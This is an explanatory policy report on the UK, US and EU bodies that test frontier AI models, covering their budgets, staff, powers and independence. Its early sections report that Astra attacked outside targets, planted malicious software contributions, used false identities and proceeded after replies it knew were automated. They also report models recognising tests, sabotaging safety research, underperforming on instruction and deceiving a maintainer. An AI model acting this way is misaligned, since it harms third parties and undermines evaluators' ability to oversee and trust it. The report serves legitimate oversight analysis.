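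In response to the accident, the institute is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block an agent, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It also plans an independent review by METR. The institute told OpenAI about the accident on 3 August, and OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. OpenAI's review is reasonable, but it could make the institute's tests less realistic.

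### Where the institute and OpenAI disagreed about Astra

By early September the institute had built a new test based on such incidents. It placed Astra in a simulated cyber challenge in which previous attempts had failed and somebody appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra tried to reach, so its actions could not hurt anyone.

When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Some of its attacks resembled those in July, including malicious contributions to public software and the use of false identities. Astra often asked the user for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies. In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it knew the replies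 were automated.

OpenAI got a different result in a related test, which placed a vulnerable internal service near a difficult task so that an agent could break in and steal the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 59.6% of cases and Astra never did. In a separate simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged 34 times for more serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September the institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks like those in July more often than earlier OpenAI models.

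Both results can be right, because a model can learn to leave a suspicious service on its own network alone and still attack strangers' software when its other approaches fail. But the institute's evidence makes OpenAI's general claim look too broad. Within about five weeks of its own accident, the institute measured something that OpenAI's published tests had not covered, which suggests that a good guess about where to look helps a lot even in a brief test.

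The institute had a serious doubt about its own result because Astra's written reasoning frequently raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can be hurt, the 12% is much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. However, in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated and then acted on them. The institute was running further experiments when OpenAI published the card.

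Disguising test environments better may not stop models from recognising them. In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent confined to an isolated part of the institute's research platform. Despite the institute's first countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name and worked out the identity of one of its human operators. Developers face the same problem. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

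The institute and OpenAI largely agreed on how well people can follow what Astra is doing. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its written reasoning, which works less well if the model can think without writing or can control what it writes. The institute found that Astra, without writing anything down, could solve about half of the competition maths problems that take a person around 31 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve about half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra's result might be inflated if the problems had been in its training data. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93% of samples, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's test of the same ability, on different samples, gave 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol for reasoning of medium length. OpenAI cited the institute's maths result in its discussion, which suggests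 that it found the measurement useful.

The institute has a longer-running test of whether models sabotage AI safety research when asked to help with it. It found no sabotage by Astra. Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise the research, a result Anthropic published in its own system card, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by Simula, a Norwegian research organisation.

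### The trends report and the persuasion study

Some of the institute's work doesn't depend on testing a model before release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public analysis of two years of tests. The institute had not published a second edition by late October 2026. The report is valuable because it covers many companies over time, which no single developer can do for its rivals' unreleased models.

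A yearly report goes out of date quickly. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the institute found models could deliberately underperform on tests when told to, but had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. This was reassuring for evaluators, because a model that hid its abilities would score too low. About seven months later, agents in the institute's tests deceived people, including a software maintainer, without being told to. That is different from failing a test on purpose, but it makes the earlier finding less reassuring.

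The institute has studied AI persuasion, which OpenAI's system card for Astra leaves out. The card's assessment of severe risks covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In December 2025 the journal Science published the institute's large-scale experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues, from the institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

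This kind of study depends less on access to weights or training records than on good experimental design, enough participants, and skilled people for the model to compete against. A public body working with a university can arrange all of these, and may be better placed than a company to publish unwelcome findings. Developers can't tell from the result which safeguard to add, since a charity or a fraudster could use the same skill. The result is more useful to ministers, who have to decide whether election or consumer law needs to change.

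### Independence and the developers' goodwill

The institute has a reason to be gentle with developers because it has no power over releases and they can stop cooperating at any time. It describes itself as their "trusted testing partner" and announces new collaborations with the companies whose models it judges. An evaluator in that position might soften a finding or delay publishing it, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

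Outsiders can see some of the ways developers control the account of these tests. The institute's GPT-5.5 jailbreak is known mainly through OpenAI's description, and OpenAI chose the requests the testers used. The Astra card opens with seven points that OpenAI considers the most important about the launch, including Astra's improved respect for boundaries. The institute's supply-chain result appears much further down, without a comparison with earlier models. The institute published that comparison, which was unfavourable, in its own account 25 days after the launch. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a security company's blog post, Gooding found "something unintentionally comical" in the way OpenAI compared the two generations.

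The July accident seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the power of the developers' models, though some commentators raised that possibility, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The institute listed its own errors in detail, and the accident embarrassed both it and the two companies. The institute said it was disclosing the incident so that others could learn from it.

The institute does not appear to have replied directly to the broader objection that voluntary access compromises its independence. The best evidence of its independence is that it published the finding about Astra, which contradicted the claims of a company whose cooperation it needs. But published findings can't show what an evaluator decided to leave out. A legal right to test models would remove the fear of losing access, though it would not by itself provide the working configurations, quick answers from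 engineers and model versions that refuse fewer requests that the institute's best results have depended on.

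## The US center that tests frontier models

The US center does much the same work as the UK institute with less than a third of the staff. It belongs to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but kept its main duties, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Like the UK institute, it cannot make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. It lost two directors between April and July 2026, and in June White House officials told it to stop publishing reports on the models it tests.

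### Agreements, classified testing and the TRAINS taskforce

The center gets models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. These cover joint research and testing before and after release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that the center had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, most of which the public has never seen.

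According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the center's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including whether they contain backdoors. The center's staff know how to test models but rely on other parts of government for knowledge of what a weapons programme needs. The center therefore convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which includes specialists from the Pentagon, the Energy Department and its laboratories, and other agencies. The center's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings, where a weapons designer can ask a model questions that are themselves secret.

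The center has a second job that is in tension with testing American models. According to NIST's page, it must guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. An official who finds a serious flaw in an American model may then have to defend its developer's interests to a foreign government.

### How the center tested a Chinese model

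CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the clearest example of the center's method. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model's weights on 16 June 2026, and the center finished its assessment on 8 July. Its staff downloaded the weights and ran them on their own cloud servers, so they knew exactly which model they were testing. They checked their set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores, then ran the model on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). For comparison, they tested American models without the outer filters that the public versions have.

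The table gives five of the nine results, as percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting software tools in another programming language (not public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported software bugs (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| ExploitBench: attacking known flaws in part of the Chrome browser (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
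| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025: advanced school mathematics (public) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. On PortBench, a private benchmark the center built, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Public benchmarks can leak into training data, but Z.ai cannot have trained the model on PortBench's tasks. Those tasks also differ in kind from the ones in the public bug-fixing test, so leaked answers may not explain the whole gap between the two results. Still, a buyer who relied on Z.ai's description would have overrated the model, and the center could show this because it had written its own test.

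To place models on one scale, the center uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing students who sit exams. The method gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), then equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). On the center's charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of completing a task, a model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance, and a model 200 points ahead has about a 76% chance. The center fitted the overall scale to 35 models and 15 benchmarks. The method can compare models that took different tests, but it gives each model a single ability score, which poorly describes a model that is strong in coding and weak in biology.

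On this scale, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in overall ability. It matched Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in cyberattacks. That month, the UK institute estimated a similar gap in cyber ability.

The center also tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when asked to build attacks step by step in ten ExploitBench tasks. None of 31 published methods of hijacking an AI agent worked on it. Anyone who runs the weights on their own computers can remove the refusals, and the center did not test a version with them removed. The center had the access needed for white-box work, but these tests relied on the model's outputs.

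A week after publishing that assessment, the center and the UK institute jointly released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 seven days earlier. The model completed the UK institute's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in one of ten attempts and on average reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The joint assessment put GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score at 24%, not 21.4%, so a difference of two or three points between models on this test probably means little.

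### What $10 million buys

Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ran to the end of September. The government's Technology Modernization Fund had lent it another $10 million over two years, bringing the 2026 total to about $15 million. Published comparisons with the UK institute disagree because some count the loan and others don't. The UK budget is about six times the US one with the loan and more than eight times without it.

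The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year. It assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people for a year and leave nothing for computing.

IFP adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads. It then adds 10% of the new total for contractors and grants, and 8% of it for computing, which the center needs to run tests. The full cost is therefore 1.1 × 1.18, or about 1.3, times the cost of staff. The figures below come from applying these proportions to the sums under discussion, with staff numbers rounded down.

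| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Staff, if all of it went on staff | Staff, after IFP's other costs | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress, fiscal 2026 | 28 | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $15 million | The same, plus the loan | 42 | 33 | $1.0 million |
| $20 million | House bill, 2026 | 57 | 44 | $1.4 million |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" center | 74 | 57 | $1.8 million |
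| $27 million | White House request, fiscal 2027 | 77 | 59 | $1.8 million |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" center | 240 | 184 | $5.7 million |
| $100 million | Amendment withdrawn in the House, 2026 | 285 | 220 | $6.8 million |

The budgets in the computing column allow little testing. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, OpenAI's 200,000-hour search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $600,000, more than half of what the center could spend on computing in a year with the loan.

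IFP's limited center would run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and backdoors, and write baseline standards. It would do little with industry or foreign governments. The equipped center would do everything the Trump administration asked of it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan. IFP allots $24.6 million of the $84 million to building evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to running tests and following AI progress, $10.2 million to sharing results and working on international standards, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. The rest covers support staff, overhead, contractors and computing.

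IFP wants Congress to give the center more money, but not all its assumptions raise the estimate. It uses one salary for all staff, which is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. Its multiplier of 1.8 comes from NIST as a whole, which runs physical laboratories, so it may overstate the cost of people who mostly need computers. IFP seems wrong, however, to lower its estimate by assuming that tests will last "many years" before they need major updates and that engineers can therefore move to other work after the first wave. Models went from failing all the UK institute's expert cyber tasks to passing most of them in about a year, and the center's mathematics tests already fail to separate the leading models. The center would need engineers to keep writing new tests, because the existing ones would soon stop being useful.

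### The 2027 request and the bills in Congress

The White House requested $27 million for the center for fiscal 2027, with an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and tracking of AI progress. Officials prepared the request before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

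The committee had already approved a bill in June, without a dissenting vote. H.R. 9363, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte with support from both parties, would write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the center needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount, and the committee's top Democrat would have voted for it, but Obernolte withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know what the center would need. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* instead cites a House rule that kept the bill within a $20 million ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. Both reasons may have played a part.

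Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had also included $100 million for the center in the draft of a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. Transformer reported that the draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress because it would have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept. Neither bill appears to have become law, and either will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

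The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so the center's budget would have dropped by a third on 1 October unless it received new money. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still put the center's allocation at $10 million a year.

The Commerce Department could raise the center's funding without a new law. IFP points out that NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, of which the agency's leaders can redirect roughly 70%. Raising the center's funding from $10 million to $84 million would take a little under a tenth of the money they can redirect. That money would come from NIST's other laboratories, which may be why nobody has done it.

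### Finding and keeping staff

The government doesn't appear to publish a staff count for the center. Transformer reported in July that the UK institute had more than three times as many people as the US center, and the UK institute has somewhat over 100. Those figures and the arithmetic above suggest roughly 30 to 45 people at the US center. AP describes the center as tiny and reports departures, but doesn't say how many people have left.

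Federal rules make it fairly easy to hire such people quickly. Agencies normally have to rate and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans. But where candidates are scarce or the need is critical, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, can let an agency skip those steps and offer the job to any qualified applicant. It has granted this direct-hire authority across government for several kinds of AI job since the end of 2023. Agencies must still advertise the jobs, which the UK institute's exemption does not require.

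Direct hire speeds up recruitment but does not raise salaries. IFP's figure of $195,200 is less than half the roughly $460,000 a year that Anthropic spends on its average employee before stock. Senior researchers would need more than the ordinary scale allows, and IFP suggests paying them on the government's special scales for senior scientists or hiring them into posts outside the normal hiring rules. Kratsios told the committee that the center should recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty", a phrase that some staff at the UK institute also use.

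Some very capable people have joined the center anyway. In April 2024 Commerce named five new leaders, including Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Two others were academics, and two already worked in the administration, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. Christiano was still the center's head of AI safety in July 2026. Transformer wrote that the center is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

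### Two directors and a halt to reports

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the center, and replaced him within days. Accounts differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of dislike for Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk the month before. Either version could make researchers at AI developers more hesitant to join the government.

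Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department during the first Trump administration. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The center was not one of the agencies given this task, although it had been running cyber tests for some time. A week later officials told it to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. The center could keep testing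 internally and with other agencies.

The halt had a reasonable motive. Officials feared that models like Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and a detailed report might show attackers which model to use. But the center's published assessments mostly give total scores and comparisons. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the center keep publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that its findings help outside researchers improve their tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

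The halt was not complete, as the center published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, after the instruction. Both models are Chinese, as is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the center reported on in May, so officials may have meant the pause to cover only American models, or may have relaxed it. AP's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" does not hold for July, but the center does not seem to have published an assessment of any model since July.

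Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November.

The name changed in the autumn, after Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the order.

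On 12 October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised the report. In November two former officials told AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If that is accurate, some staff answer to the White House even though the center's formal chain of command still runs through NIST and Commerce.

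Even that arrangement may not last. Shortly after the November elections, the administration replaced Cairncross as cyber director with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, because Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Davies's former office had ordered Anthropic's products removed from the Pentagon. If Davies also takes over Cairncross's role at the center, one of the center's overseers will come from a department that is in court against one of the companies the center tests.

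The center has kept working on how to test models. By early December, NIST was inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on the center's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. It had also announced practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of models. The UK institute's accident in July had shown that such guidance was badly needed.

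### Does anyone have to listen?

In mid-2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A government needs its own experts for decisions like these. Fall's office seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall held technical meetings with the company. But Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little influence, and that the outcome depended on people the president listens to, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) similarly describes Wiles, who had not usually handled AI policy, as receptive to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to banks.

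Export controls involve trade and diplomacy, so test results alone would never have settled the matter. Findings that changed the terms of a release would count for more, but there is little public evidence of that either. Transformer notes that the developers' safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the UK institute found and none that the center found. However, developers choose what goes into those reports, and the center may have shared some findings through classified channels. Brundage and colleagues credit the center with finding problems that developers fixed before earlier releases.

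A White House official told The Information that trouble coordinating with Commerce was the reason for moving the center's leaders closer to where AI decisions are made. Supporters told AP that the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence, since people around the president largely made the decision on Mythos. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry.

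The first six months of closer ties to the White House support the critics. If The Information's dates are right, Kratsios and Cairncross were already helping to manage the center when the June order gave cyber benchmarking to other agencies and when Cairncross helped to halt the center's reports. Kratsios supported a larger budget, but the money had not arrived by November. The White House may still listen to staff who work there more than Commerce did, though outsiders would find it hard to tell what those staff had advised.

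H.R. 9363 would protect the center against a hostile administration, because abolishing it would then take an act of Congress. It would not require developers to submit models or officials to read the results. The Great American AI Act would have gone further by moving the center out of NIST but keeping it within Commerce, and by having it license the private auditors that frontier developers would have to hire.

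Some members of Congress want to move the center out of the Commerce Department, because that department exists to promote business and a safety finding can hurt a business. They have discussed the Energy, State and Defense departments as alternatives, and H.R. 9363 would commission a study of moving the center out of NIST. Energy has the strongest case, since it already employs nuclear weapons scientists and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Defense would be an awkward choice because it buys models from the developers the center tests.

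A fully separate agency would be the most independent option, but it would need its own lawyers, recruiters and security staff, which NIST now provides. With about 33 people, the center would have to give up researchers to fill those posts. It could manage with IFP's figure of 184 people, so the case for a separate agency depends on Congress first funding the larger staff.

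## The European AI Office and its legal powers of inspection

A developer that refuses to let European officials examine its model risks a large fine. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, gives the European Commission powers over companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, whereas the British and American testing bodies depend on voluntary agreements. The Commission set up the AI Office within its digital department in 2024, and the Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent developers written questions, but it did not appear to have fined any of them or ordered access to a model. Its safety unit, which would do much of the technical work, had 38 people in July.

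### What officials can demand

The Act sets out the powers over models in four articles. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the first three as steps the Commission can take in turn, all backed by fines.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and information | To check whether a developer is meeting its duties |
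| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts, and require access to it | If the information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If the developer breaks the rules or does not cooperate |

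Systemic risk is the Act's term for the danger that a very capable model causes large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. Developers of such models must test them, including by trying to misuse them, and must report serious incidents.

If an evaluator such as METR has only a developer's assurance about its internal results, the Commission could use Article 91 to require the developer to produce them, provided they bear on the developer's legal duties. It could also fine the developer for an incomplete or misleading answer.

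The value of Article 92 depends on the kind of access it provides. The European Commission's *Article 92* page mentions APIs (the interfaces through which other software sends a model requests) and "other technical means, including source code". An API usually gives black-box access, which the UK institute already gets without a law, and source code is not much better without the weights. The Commission's draft of a more detailed regulation on access also covered weights and the computers that host the model, according to CMS. Evaluators with access to all of these could do white-box work. The final version came into force on 10 August 2026. It also sets out how the Commission selects outside experts and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

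Before demanding access or ordering a change, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. An office short of evaluators has a reason to prefer this route, but someone still has to judge whether the promised safeguard would work.

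The Act has limits that more staff would not remove. Developers don't have to wait for approval before releasing a model. The Commission calculates the maximum fine from the previous year's turnover, so a developer whose turnover doubles every year would pay at most 1.5% of its current turnover. Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. Under Article 101, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

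A second set of powers covers AI systems, which are products such as ChatGPT that companies build on models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the Office the only supervisor of most products whose maker also developed the underlying model. For these products, officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices. If a company refuses, they can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. But officials can enter premises only in the EU, and most frontier developers do most of their research elsewhere.

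National authorities supervise most products that an integrator builds on another developer's model. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact. The deadline had been August 2025.

### Which powers apply in December 2026

All four articles on models apply. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change either date. Companies that released a model before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), so the powers already cover any model first released in the EU in 2026.

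The Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that affect people's jobs or education. Most of these rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Until then, officials can use their new right to enter premises mainly to enforce the Act's bans, for example on systems that manipulate people harmfully, and its rules on labelling AI content. The Office's strongest physical powers therefore apply mainly to the rules least related to frontier risk.

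### 145 staff, of whom 38 work on safety

When the Office launched in May 2024, the Commission announced that it would have 140 staff (Eunews, 2024). The Office took about two years to reach that number; a Commission official gave the latest figure to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. In the meantime, the Commission raised its target and then missed it. Euronews (2025) reported a plan to grow from 100 posts to 140 by the end of 2025. A month later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave a target of 202 full-time posts by the same date, in Virkkunen (2025), *Answer for question E-001868/25*. By autumn the Office had more than 125 staff and hoped to add 35, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

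| Date | Staff | Target |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Launch | 140 |
| May 2025 | 100 | 140 by the end of 2025 |
| June 2025 | Not given | 202 by the end of 2025 |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | About 160 by the end of 2025 |
| July 2026 | 145 | 183, if the 2027 EU budget allows |

The figure of 202 may include staff that the other counts leave out, but the Office would still be short of it after hiring everyone it has asked for.

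Of the 145 staff, 34 work in the regulation and compliance unit and 38 in the AI safety unit. The other half work in other teams, including ones that promote robotics and AI in health care. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told a Polish member of the European Parliament in June 2026 that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. On those figures, the unit has about 20 to 40 technical specialists, compared with more than 100 at the UK institute.

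Critics agree that this is too few staff but differ on how many would be enough. Axel Voss, a German MEP who worked on the Act, wrote that the two units should have more than 200 staff between them. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two units have 72 staff now, and will have 110 if all 38 proposed recruits join.

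Those recruits have not been hired yet. The Associated Press reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the Office by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies (McNeil 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). But the posts depend on the 2027 budget, as Soares reported the day before. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes about 40 openings across 2027, which the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel. Some will go to lawyers, paralegals and operations staff.

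### A one-year contract in Brussels

The notice lists the right kinds of technical specialists, including experts in testing and breaking models, securing model weights, AI hardware, and biological and cyber risks. The terms are less appealing to candidates, who get a one-year contract that the Commission can extend up to a total of six years. That maximum is three times as long as the UK institute's 24-month appointments, but the initial commitment is half as long, and an investigation that leads to a fine could easily last more than a year. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus says the Office should have enough "permanent personnel" with deep technical expertise, but these posts are temporary.

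Hiring takes several steps:

1. The candidate registers in the EU's recruitment database and fills in a separate form for the AI Office. The deadline was 8 September 2026.
2. When a post opens, officials search the forms for the best matches.
3. The candidates they pick may have to sit multiple-choice tests, which everyone must pass before the Commission can hire them.
4. The Office may also interview them, with no promise of a job.

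Someone who applied on time could therefore wait more than a year to hear anything. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Conflict-of-interest rules also apply to the posts and could matter a great deal to anyone who owns shares in a developer, but the notice doesn't explain them.

Recruits must be EU citizens and know a second EU language. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that there is probably no formal quota by nationality but that there is political pressure to hire from all 27 member states. EU institutions may employ non-EU citizens under certain conditions, as the Commission said in 2023 when critics attacked it for choosing an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist. Scott Morton withdrew after French President Emmanuel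 Macron and others objected, and an official considering an exception for an American AI researcher would probably remember that.

Pay is another obstacle to recruitment. Job adverts that Transformer examined in 2025 listed salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the Act, said these salaries would be good in almost any other sector but were not competitive for AI experts. The top of the range is below the UK institute's highest advertised salary of £145,000. At least two people left the Office for the UK institute in 2025, although Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from the institute to the Office, and the safety unit also recruited Simon Möller from Google.

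The Office took longest to fill its senior posts. The safety unit had no permanent head from June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had worked on digital policy for two decades, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty a year later. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had taken the role by August 2026.

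### Sixty outside experts

The Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to address some of these difficulties. The Commission chooses the members for their knowledge of AI, and they must be independent of AI companies. The panel has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the start of August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

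The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert gives the Commission grounds to evaluate the model but does not force it to. The Commission can appoint panel members to do the evaluation. The panel could help in a dispute, because a developer would find it harder to dismiss a respected professor's finding than one from a junior official on a one-year contract.

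The panel's 60 advisers are unlikely to work full-time as evaluators, since they presumably have other jobs and also advise national authorities, which can call on them for a fee. The independence rule protects the panel from the conflicts of interest that have troubled the UK government, but it also excludes everyone who currently works at a frontier developer, where most of the recent experience is. Evaluations also need staff to set up the tests, run them securely and keep the developer's secrets. The Commission can find some of these staff in its own science service, the Joint Research Centre, which already studies the algorithms of large online platforms.

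### The first requests

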